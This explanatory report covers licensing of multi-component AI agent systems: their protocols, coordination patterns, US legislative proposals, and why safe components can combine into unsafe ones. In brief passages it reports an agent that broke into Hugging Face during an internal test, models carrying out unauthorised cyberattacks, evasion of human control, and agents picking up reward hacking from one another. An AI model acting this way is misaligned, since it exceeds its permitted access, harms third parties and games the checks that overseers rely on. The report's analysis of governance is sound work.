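# Licensing AI Systems Made of Several Components, and Licensing Their Parts

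## What a multi-component AI system is and what a licence does

A multi-component AI system is one whose behaviour comes from several interacting parts. Many AI products are built this way. For example, a company that sells an automated programming service may take a language model from one developer and tools from several others, write the software that joins them, and run everything on rented computers. A component, or part, is anything in the system that someone can supply, replace or approve separately, such as a model, a tool or a data centre. The integrator is the company that assembles the components and is responsible for the result.

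In regulation, a licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks, but none appears to license multi-component AI systems as such. Researchers have proposed licensing the most capable AI models. The European Union has binding rules for both models and the systems that companies build on them, but it does not require a general licence. With an assembled system, unlike a single model, the authority first has to decide which thing it is licensing.

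### From a model to an agent

The model is a large neural network that its developer trains on a great deal of data. Developers and regulators measure the size of that training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it took. (FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second.) After training, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, run a program or send an email unless other software acts on its output.

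That software is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request:

1. The user types the request. The scaffold places it at the end of a longer text, the prompt, which also holds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder where the work takes place.
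2. The scaffold sends the prompt to a server that runs the model.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it (read a certain file, for example).
4. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again.
5. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

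One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold also has to replace the record of a long job with a condensed version.

Several parties contribute to what the model reads. In Codex, the server's operator writes the highest-ranking message in the prompt, the scaffold supplies the basic instructions and tools, and the user can add more of both. The model can be replaced, because a setting determines which server the scaffold contacts and any server with the same interface will work.

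A model that works through such a loop is an agent, meaning that it plans and acts through tools with limited human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model. The coding agents in its survey write and test code, commit it to a repository (where a team keeps its code) and deploy it to a trial environment. They need access to cloud infrastructure and to package managers, which fetch other people's code.

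### Connecting tools and other agents

Tools often come from outside suppliers, and shared protocols let them work with many agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation (2026) calls the AI application the host and each program that offers tools a server. A server may run on the user's machine or on a remote one. The host requests a list of tools from every connected server and merges the lists into one registry for the model. When the model produces a tool call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model.

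Such a system is hard to describe in a legal document for two reasons. First, a server can change its list of tools while the system is running, and the host can then update the tools available to the model mid-conversation. Second, safeguards in the scaffold may not cover all the tools. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

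Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another, including one from a different company, much as MCP lets an agent use tools. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect the assistant in its operating system with the agents inside individual apps.

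*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how one agent delegates work to another. An agent publishes a card, a file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card and sends a message, which normally opens a task. The task moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and the finished work comes back as an artifact. The delegating agent can see the card, the task's state and the result, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. An integrator that relies on outside agents may therefore not know everything its system contains.

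### Coordinators, scale and data centres

When several agents share a job, an agent or program called the coordinator usually splits it up and assigns the pieces. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to connect agents, which differ mainly in the route information takes.

| Pattern | How information moves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator and verifier | One agent drafts; another accepts the draft or returns it with comments | Replies to customer-support tickets |
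| Orchestrator and subagents | A lead agent hands out short tasks, and each subagent reports back to it | Code review |
| Agent team | Long-lived workers take tasks from a shared queue | Moving a large codebase to a new framework |
| Message bus | Agents publish messages by topic, and a router delivers them to subscribers | Handling security alerts |
| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store, with no central coordinator | Research across several kinds of source |

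An interaction graph shows which components may send messages or instructions to which others. With an orchestrator, the graph looks like a star because all messages and instructions go through the lead agent. With shared state, any agent can affect any other through the common store, even though no two agents exchange messages directly. Some systems also have a gateway, a monitored point that messages between groups of components must pass through. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts gateway software that manages routing and policy and lets operators observe the traffic.

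The arrangement of agents can matter a good deal to what a system achieves. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin at the programming software company Cursor, describes a first attempt in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. A lock stopped two agents from taking the same task, but agents held the locks too long, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. The team then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them, and added a judge agent to decide after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then run at once, and the system wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Cursor also began to use different models for different roles. This is a company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, so better models or instructions may explain some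 of the improvement.

Systems vary widely in size. OpenAI's *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories* describes routine maintenance at a food-delivery company. The company's platform has completed more than 25,000 agent runs, each in an isolated sandbox, at an average model cost of four US cents per run. At the other extreme, OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents to work in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid flow, and had a solution in 88 hours. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI says it cracked 90-year-old maths problem in 88 hours* (2026) reports that those agents exchanged nearly 3 million messages.

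So far, adding more agents has not brought proportionate gains. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus 5.5 model, in which the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 did far better than smaller groups within two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up when they had more time.

All of this runs in data centres, which hold the chips used to train and operate models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) points out that many AI developers rent this hardware or get access to it through partnerships with firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The hardware owner, the model developer and the integrator can therefore be three separate companies.

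### What makes a permission a licence

A licence is permission that must be obtained before an activity begins. It carries conditions that continue to bind the holder afterwards, and the authority can withdraw it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which discusses licensing as one option for the most capable models, finds much the same pattern across high-risk industries. In the EU, for instance, a bank needs a licence to operate, and its supervisor can revoke it under certain conditions.

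For AI, the licensed activity might be training a model, offering it widely, or both. The licence could attach to the activity or to the company that carries it out. The possible conditions that Anderljung and colleagues mention include security measures against theft of the model, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

Registration puts a company or product on an official list so that the authority knows it exists. Plain registration involves no judgement about whether the activity should go ahead, but some schemes that use the name require more. In the United States, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must "register" under the Federal Select Agent Program, and must also carry out security risk assessments, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Anderljung and colleagues count the programme among schemes that require approval.

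Certification is a statement by an assessor that a product or company meets a standard. It is often voluntary, in which case a firm can trade without it. In an audit, an auditor checks a company against a standard and reports findings, and someone else decides what to do about them. A licensing authority can require either as a condition of the licence. Under ordinary supervision, companies don't need permission before they act, and the authority penalises those that break the rules. Whether AI needs anything stricter than ordinary supervision is disputed.

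The owner of software or a model uses a copyright licence to tell other people how they may copy and use the work. For example, a developer can attach the Responsible AI License to a model it puts online to restrict the purposes for which others may use it. The owner may also need a public licence, which is permission from the state.

### Tiers and layers

Tiered licensing sets stricter requirements as risk, capability or scale rises. For example, someone who has passed the driving test for a car generally has to pass another before driving a heavy lorry. Layered licensing requires separate licences for different levels of one operation. A pub in England normally needs a premises licence for the place and a personal licence for the person who supervises alcohol sales. If either lapses, the pub has to stop selling alcohol.

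The EU's AI Act has a similar tier, but without a licence. The provider of a general-purpose model has extra obligations if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP or if the European Commission designates it. The Act also has something like layers. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately, and the provider of each has its own duties.

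In Smith's example of layered licensing, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres where training takes place. OpenAI would need one licence to develop a model there and another to deploy it. These proposed layers follow the life of a single model. In a multi-component system, licences could also cover the scaffold, the tools, the coordinator and the finished service. A part licence covers one component and states the conditions under which companies may build it into systems. A system licence covers the assembled whole in a stated configuration and use. Any layer can have tiers, with stricter terms for a very large data centre than for a small one, for example.

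### An invented example

An imaginary company maintains software for other firms. Its service runs 200 agents at once, one coordinator and 199 specialists. The service has eight components, each of which can change without the others: two models from different developers, a coordinating program, a scaffold and four tools. Each model took 6×10^24 FLOP to train. The company rents its computing from a cloud provider.

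The agents far outnumber the components because every agent is a running copy of one of the two models, with its own instructions and share of the work. Updating one model can therefore change the behaviour of many agents at once.

Suppose a customer wants to replace a piece of shared code that has a security flaw, wherever it occurs in several hundred repositories. The coordinator, which runs inside the coordinating program, finds the affected repositories and assigns them to specialists. Each specialist uses the loop of model, scaffold and tool call to read the code, change it, run the tests and report back. The coordinator collects the reports and sends the customer a summary. By then the customer's code may have passed through software from as many as eight suppliers, on machines owned by yet another company.

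Each model's training compute is 40 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Together the two took 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the Act applies it to each model separately.

### The decisions, in order

An authority that wanted to regulate this company would have to decide:

1. whether the service needs a licence at all, or whether registration, audits or ordinary supervision would be enough;
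2. whether to license the parts, the assembled service or both;
3. where the system begins and ends, and which tier it falls in;
4. what conditions to set on its architecture, its scale and the communication between its components;
5. what a part licence should permit when the same model or tool goes into many other systems;
6. how to assess a whole that consists of approved parts, and which later changes need fresh approval;
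7. how to check that the system in operation matches the one in the licence;
8. which company answers for a failure, and when and how to withdraw a licence on which other systems depend.

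## Choosing between a licence and lighter oversight

Most products go on sale under ordinary supervision. If one proves harmful, a court can award damages and a regulator can impose a fine or order a recall. A licence requirement delays safe products as much as dangerous ones, so an authority needs some reason to believe that acting after the harm would be too late.

### When permission should come first

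The case for a licence is good when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and remedies afterwards are weak. In an early version of this test, Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests they could cause large-scale harm and other forms of regulation appear inadequate. Their examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

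AI models are unusually hard to recall. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMa model. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. If an authority found a dangerous ability in a model after a leak like that, it could fine the developer but couldn't retrieve the copies.

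Fines and damages are also limited by what the company can pay. A firm worth $100 million would lose everything in an accident that costs $100 million and no more in one that costs $10 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. When a criminal or a hostile government misuses a model, the party most at fault may be beyond the reach of any court.

The imaginary code-maintenance company would mostly fail this test. If one of its 200 agents damages a customer's code, the customer can usually restore the previous version and claim under the contract. Ordinary supervision would probably be enough, perhaps with registration. The answer might change, even with the same models, if the customers ran hospitals or power grids and the agents could install updates without human review, because one bad update could do serious damage in many places at once.

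In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the AI systems of the day might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes current models that solve complex problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The case for a licence is now stronger, but a licensing authority still needs the safety standards, reliable tests and expert staff that Anderljung and colleagues set as preconditions. Without them it can't tell a good application from a bad one, and companies that know more than the regulator may end up steering its decisions.

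### Before release or before training

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two points at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence would allow a developer to offer a model widely after showing that it met the safety standards. Medicines are regulated this way, since a company must test a drug before selling it. A development licence would be required earlier, to create the model. This is less common, but there are precedents. In the United States, someone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under restrictions.

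A deployment licence might not be enough, for several reasons. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and let outside workers test them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on general release, because the developer uses them to make other products to sell.

An incident in July 2026 supports the argument. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. A deployment licence would not have covered that test, but a development licence could have set conditions for it, such as limits on the agent's internet access.

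The distinction is even weaker for a multi-component system. An integrator may train no models, so its development work consists of connecting models to tools and testing the result. If the tools are real, those tests can affect the outside world.

### Whether a government could enforce it

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule. To catch them, the government would have to monitor data centres for customers who use a lot of computing power. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve, so the monitoring would have to become more intrusive over time and would need unprecedented international cooperation.

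Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on cost comes partly from image recognition, where the cost of training a classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed that path, one that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 60 days on 384 chips, or about 553,000 chip-hours, and they put the rental price at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. The total is therefore between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and their estimate holds only if the price was near the bottom of the range (bulk buyers generally pay less). Many organisations could afford either sum, and they conclude that licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

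A delay of a few years could still be valuable, but only if somebody uses the time to put protections in place. Anderljung and colleagues compare the most capable models to newly discovered security flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has had time to issue a patch. For biological weapons, the equivalent of a patch might be a rule that companies making DNA to order must screen for dangerous sequences.

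The enforcement objection also applies more to misuse than to accidents. Governments license airlines mainly to prevent crashes, and the licences are worth having even though hijackers ignore them. Large, law-abiding companies run many of the AI systems that other people depend on, and these companies are likely to apply for a licence if the law requires one.

### Models that anyone can download

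Open-weight models are the hardest case for licensing because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compares them to pirate radio and predicts "pirate AI". The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for unlicensed broadcasters, and one station it closed consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An AI pirate may be harder to catch, because a radio station has to transmit to reach anyone, while a person can run a downloaded model in private.

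By late 2026 open-weight models had spread well beyond hobbyists. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that both startups and large firms choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

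A US authority can't compel a Chinese company to apply for a licence, and it can't withdraw weights already on thousands of computers. If the rules bind only American developers, some customers may switch to foreign models that nobody has assessed. These are strong reasons not to rely on a licence for model developers alone.

But the companies in the report are well known and have offices and customers in the United States, so an authority could require them to hold a licence for the finished service, whichever model it uses, or forbid certain models in certain uses. The chairs propose something similar when they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Open weights therefore weaken a licence for the model much more than a licence for the system. Neither licence would stop a criminal with a private copy and enough hardware. Governments have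 to rely on other defences against that threat, such as better computer security and the screening of DNA orders.

### Competition and the regulator's independence

Licensing may also help the companies that need the most supervision. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale, and Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal. According to a Brookings essay, licences inherently exclude competitors. The essay cites the FCC's experience with more than three million radio-frequency licences. Broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licences, but the industry gradually got those obligations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the holders' business.

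The FCC has to limit the number of licences because two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. An AI authority would have no such reason to limit them, and could license every applicant that met the conditions, as governments do with drivers. The cost of applying would still burden a small company more than a large one, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

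Kapoor and Narayanan worry about what follows if only a handful of companies can build leading models. When thousands of apps use the same model, a single security flaw affects all of them. A job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same screening tool. A few developers would greatly influence what people can say to a chatbot and what they hear from it. Those developers could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

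Much of this concentration exists without licences, because building the most capable models costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but a licence could make it worse. The shared-flaw problem is especially relevant to multi-component systems, because integrators who have to choose from a short list of approved models will end up with the same weakness in many supposedly independent systems. An authority can partly guard against capture by the industry. Anderljung and colleagues mention independent experts, regular reviews of the rules, and a waiting period before officials may take jobs at the companies they regulated.

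A Brookings essay proposes standards for everyone who offers AI and an agency to enforce them, but no licences. The proposal follows the FCC's approach to electrical goods. The talking Tickle Me Elmo doll emitted a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's limits, but the agency didn't tell the maker how to design it. A product that can do serious damage before anyone notices needs to be tested against such a standard before sale. The standard then works much like a licence, except that any maker whose product passes can sell it.

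### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept the need for rules at the frontier but think most proposals regulate the wrong thing. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI and put much less emphasis on particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

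They criticise thresholds based on training compute in particular. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type perform better when they have more computing power to work through a question, and training compute doesn't include that computing power.

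Several of their examples involve more than one component. A group of dozens or hundreds of small models may be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little compute to train. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has it. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. Some failures don't involve a model's properties, such as when a company fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

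Financial regulation is their main precedent. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A spending threshold also exempts startups and seldom needs updating.

The proposal has a large gap for multi-component systems, because the company that assembles the system may not be the one that spends heavily on development. The imaginary code-maintenance company buys its models and might spend a few million dollars a year on development. It would fall far below the $1 billion threshold even if it ran 20,000 agents instead of 200. Its model suppliers might reach the threshold, but they don't decide which tools the agents get or whose code they can change.

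Company-based regulation is also compatible with licensing, because Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the requirements should be. An authority could license a large developer as a company and separately license its riskiest systems.

### US policy in December 2026

The United States has no general licensing requirement for AI, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any intention to create a mandatory one. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that AP describes as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

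The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier before.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
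| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Retain a licensed assessor to judge its safety measures continuously |

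The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) therefore combines a compute threshold with the kind of spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. It would license assessors rather than developers. An assessor would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for its assessments. It would lose the licence if, for example, its methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

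Under the FRONTIER Act, developers wouldn't need permission to train or release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so a model would stay on the market when the evidence was unclear. A licence would require the developer to make its case first, which would keep such a model off the market.

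The bill would not apply to most integrators. A company that trains no frontier model is not a frontier developer, however many agents it runs. Each model in the invented example took about one-seventeenth of the threshold compute to train. The government could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

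LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no step after the bill's referral to two House committees in July. Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The original would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports, while the new version would override only weaker state laws. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text a week later. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

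A Senate draft would go further. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Under these terms, a developer could release its model unless the government objected, so the scheme would resemble a licence only when officials intervened.

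Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. The negotiators had published no text by then. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no clear consensus in Congress on what a final bill should include.

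Some proposals come closer to requiring prior permission. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could write the tests that a licence depends on, but it would be a licensing authority only if the law made its approval compulsory.

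Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has suggested that existing powers are sufficient and that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A general AI licence therefore looks unlikely soon, while audits and incident reports have a better chance because they have support in both parties.

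### Matching the instrument to the risk

One reason to start with lighter measures is that registration and incident reports provide evidence about whether stricter rules are necessary. For the worst risks, however, the first clear evidence may be a disaster, so an authority has to rely on tests and near misses, such as the Hugging Face breach, and accept that it will sometimes be too strict.

The table below is a suggestion and does not follow any existing law.

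| Risk | Suitable instrument | Signs that it is too light | Signs that it is too strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited harm that the company can repair and pay for | Ordinary supervision | Victims go without compensation, or the authority learns of serious failures from the press | Compliance costs far exceed the harm that the rules could prevent |
| Uncertain risk in a widely used system | Registration and incident reports | The same failure recurs at several companies after a warning | Several years of reliable reports reveal nothing serious |
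| Serious harm that the authority could stop in time | Compulsory standards, independent audits and a power to suspend | Suspension orders repeatedly come after the damage | Audits find only trivial faults, and companies without audits do no worse |
| Severe, irreversible harm after release | Deployment licence | Thefts or accidents happen before the licence applies | Reviews delay safe systems and almost never lead to a refusal or a safety improvement |
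| Severe, irreversible harm during training or internal testing | Development licence, followed by a deployment licence | Serious incidents continue at licensed developers, or capable developers operate outside the scheme | Small developers leave the market, and tests show that their models lacked dangerous abilities |

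## Deciding whether to license parts, whole systems or both

If an authority requires licences for some AI services, licensing only their parts would save a great deal of work but could let unsafe services through, because safe parts can form an unsafe combination even in some very simple cases. The authority would approve each part once and let integrators combine approved parts as they liked. One model may be used in thousands of services, and nobody would have to examine it again for each of them.

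### How two safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In the imaginary code-maintenance service, suppose one agent can read the customer's code, including passwords that programmers have left in it, but can't contact anyone outside the service. A second agent can email anyone but can't see the code. Both agents meet the authority's requirement that no part be able to send a customer's secrets to outsiders. But once the first agent can send messages to the second, the service can email a password to a stranger. This could happen without an attack if the first agent quoted the password in a report on the code and the second sent that report to the wrong address.

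*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together. The smallest case needs only three capabilities and one rule of the form "A and B together give C", where A might be reading secrets, B sending email and C leaking the secrets. A reviewer who works out only what each part could lead to by itself will miss the leak, however careful the review. The problem can't arise if every dangerous capability follows from some single other capability, because an agent with that one capability could do the harm alone, and a test of that agent could reveal it. The proof doesn't establish how often harmful combinations occur.

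Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also find that agents with proofs of safety can behave unsafely in a group. Even for single agents, they find that no algorithm can predict in every case whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can always be answered, but answering it is PSPACE-complete. This means, roughly, that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method. These results are about agents in general, so they don't rule out a proof for a particular, restricted agent. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection can't send email, whatever model it runs.

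Testing every combination isn't practical either. The company's eight components can form 247 groups of two or more, including 28 pairs. Varying how many agents run at once or the order in which they exchange messages would add more combinations.

### When approval carries over

Software engineers have a well-established way to reason about the parts of a system, the assume-guarantee contract, which states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as that assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a separate policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee is that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount.

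Approval of the parts carries over to the whole system if each part's guarantee satisfies what the next part assumes, and if the guarantees together ensure that the system meets its safety requirement. In the password example, the email agent might guarantee that its messages contain no secrets if the text it receives contains none. The reading agent would then have to guarantee that it removes secrets from everything it passes on. Its existing guarantee, that it contacts nobody outside the service, is true but doesn't satisfy the email agent's assumption.

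Under the formal definition, a part meets its contract if everything it does either falls within the guarantee or happens when the assumption is false. An email agent that forwards a password therefore complies if the reading agent supplied the password. Every licensed part could comply while the service leaks passwords, unless someone, most obviously the integrator, is responsible for making sure that the assumptions hold.

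Some checks also belong to no single part. Imagine two payment agents that share a budget of $10,000. If each guarantees to spend no more than $10,000, both can comply and spend $20,000 between them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a condition that prevents this. Call the two agents' payments a₁ and a₂, their allowances b₁ and b₂, and the budget B:

- if a₁ ≤ b₁, a₂ ≤ b₂ and b₁ + b₂ ≤ B, then a₁ + a₂ ≤ B.

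Allowances of $6,000 and $4,000 would satisfy the overall limit, B. A licence for a part could require an agent to stay within its own allowance. But only someone who knows both allowances can check that their sum is within the limit (b₁ + b₂ ≤ B), so that condition belongs in a licence for the whole system.

Parts can also depend on each other. A planning agent may be safe only if a checking agent rejects unauthorised tasks, which the checking agent can do only if the planning agent describes each task accurately. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with such cases by putting all the obligations into one contract, in which each agent assumes that the others meet theirs. An authority would have to assess the two agents together, because approval of either depends on the other.

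For systems built on language models, most of this is still theory. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no general method for verifying a multi-agent system from its parts, one that would work for any layout. It lists contracts as an open challenge when agents' output varies from run to run. If the reading agent removed secrets correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and 10,000 of its reports in a month needed a secret removed, about ten would still leak one. An ordinary program that blocks email to any address outside the customer's company would give a much firmer guarantee, so a contract should rely on the software around the model where possible.

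Even a firm guarantee may not cover the risk that concerns the parties. A cap on total payments, for example, does not stop an agent from paying a fraudster, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* calls for the parties to check that the formal protection is the one they intend.

### Abilities that a test of the model can miss

The importance of the logical problem depends on how much a system can do that its model can't. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways a system can gain capability while its base model stays the same.

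An inference gain comes from giving a model more computing power while it works on a question. In one example, a small open model called Qwen3-4B matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it produce many attempts and combine them repeatedly. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

A systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and arrangements of several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Building a scaffold costs less than training a model, and anyone can copy a published one. A model's developer tries many scaffolds before release but can't try every one that customers will later build.

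An asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as classified data or unpublished details of a dangerous pathogen. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have. If one of the models in the invented example, which took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, gained that much on a certain task, it would perform that task like a model trained with 6×10^27 FLOP, which is 600 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The gain would be confined to that task, and few organisations hold such assets, so an authority could look for this problem in a few places.

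Most systems don't gain this much. According to Goemans and colleagues, most AI products don't meaningfully advance the frontier, and standard tools and prompts barely change the risk. This is a good reason not to require a system licence from every company that puts a chatbot on its website.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety research assumes that AGI will first appear as a single model from a single developer.

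Tomašev and colleagues give a financial report as a small-scale example. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator assembles the report. No single agent could do the whole job. If enough specialists can find and hire each other through protocols such as MCP and A2A, the network might be able to do most of what people do. It could gain this ability suddenly, for instance when someone introduces a better coordinator, and the change might go unnoticed because nobody tests the network as a unit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. They also propose controls on the structure of agent markets, such as insulating them from the open internet.

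The hypothesis is a forecast, and part of the case for it has weakened. In December 2025 that case included the failure of most models at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Single agents have improved a great deal since then, so one model might get there before a patchwork does. The economic argument still holds, since a cheap specialist model is often good enough and few customers will pay for the best model on every task. The main difficulty for a licensing authority is that a patchwork might have no integrator, in which case nobody would apply for a system licence and the authority could license only the parts.

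### How agents behave in groups

The best experimental evidence concerns behaviour more than ability. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether they pick up reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

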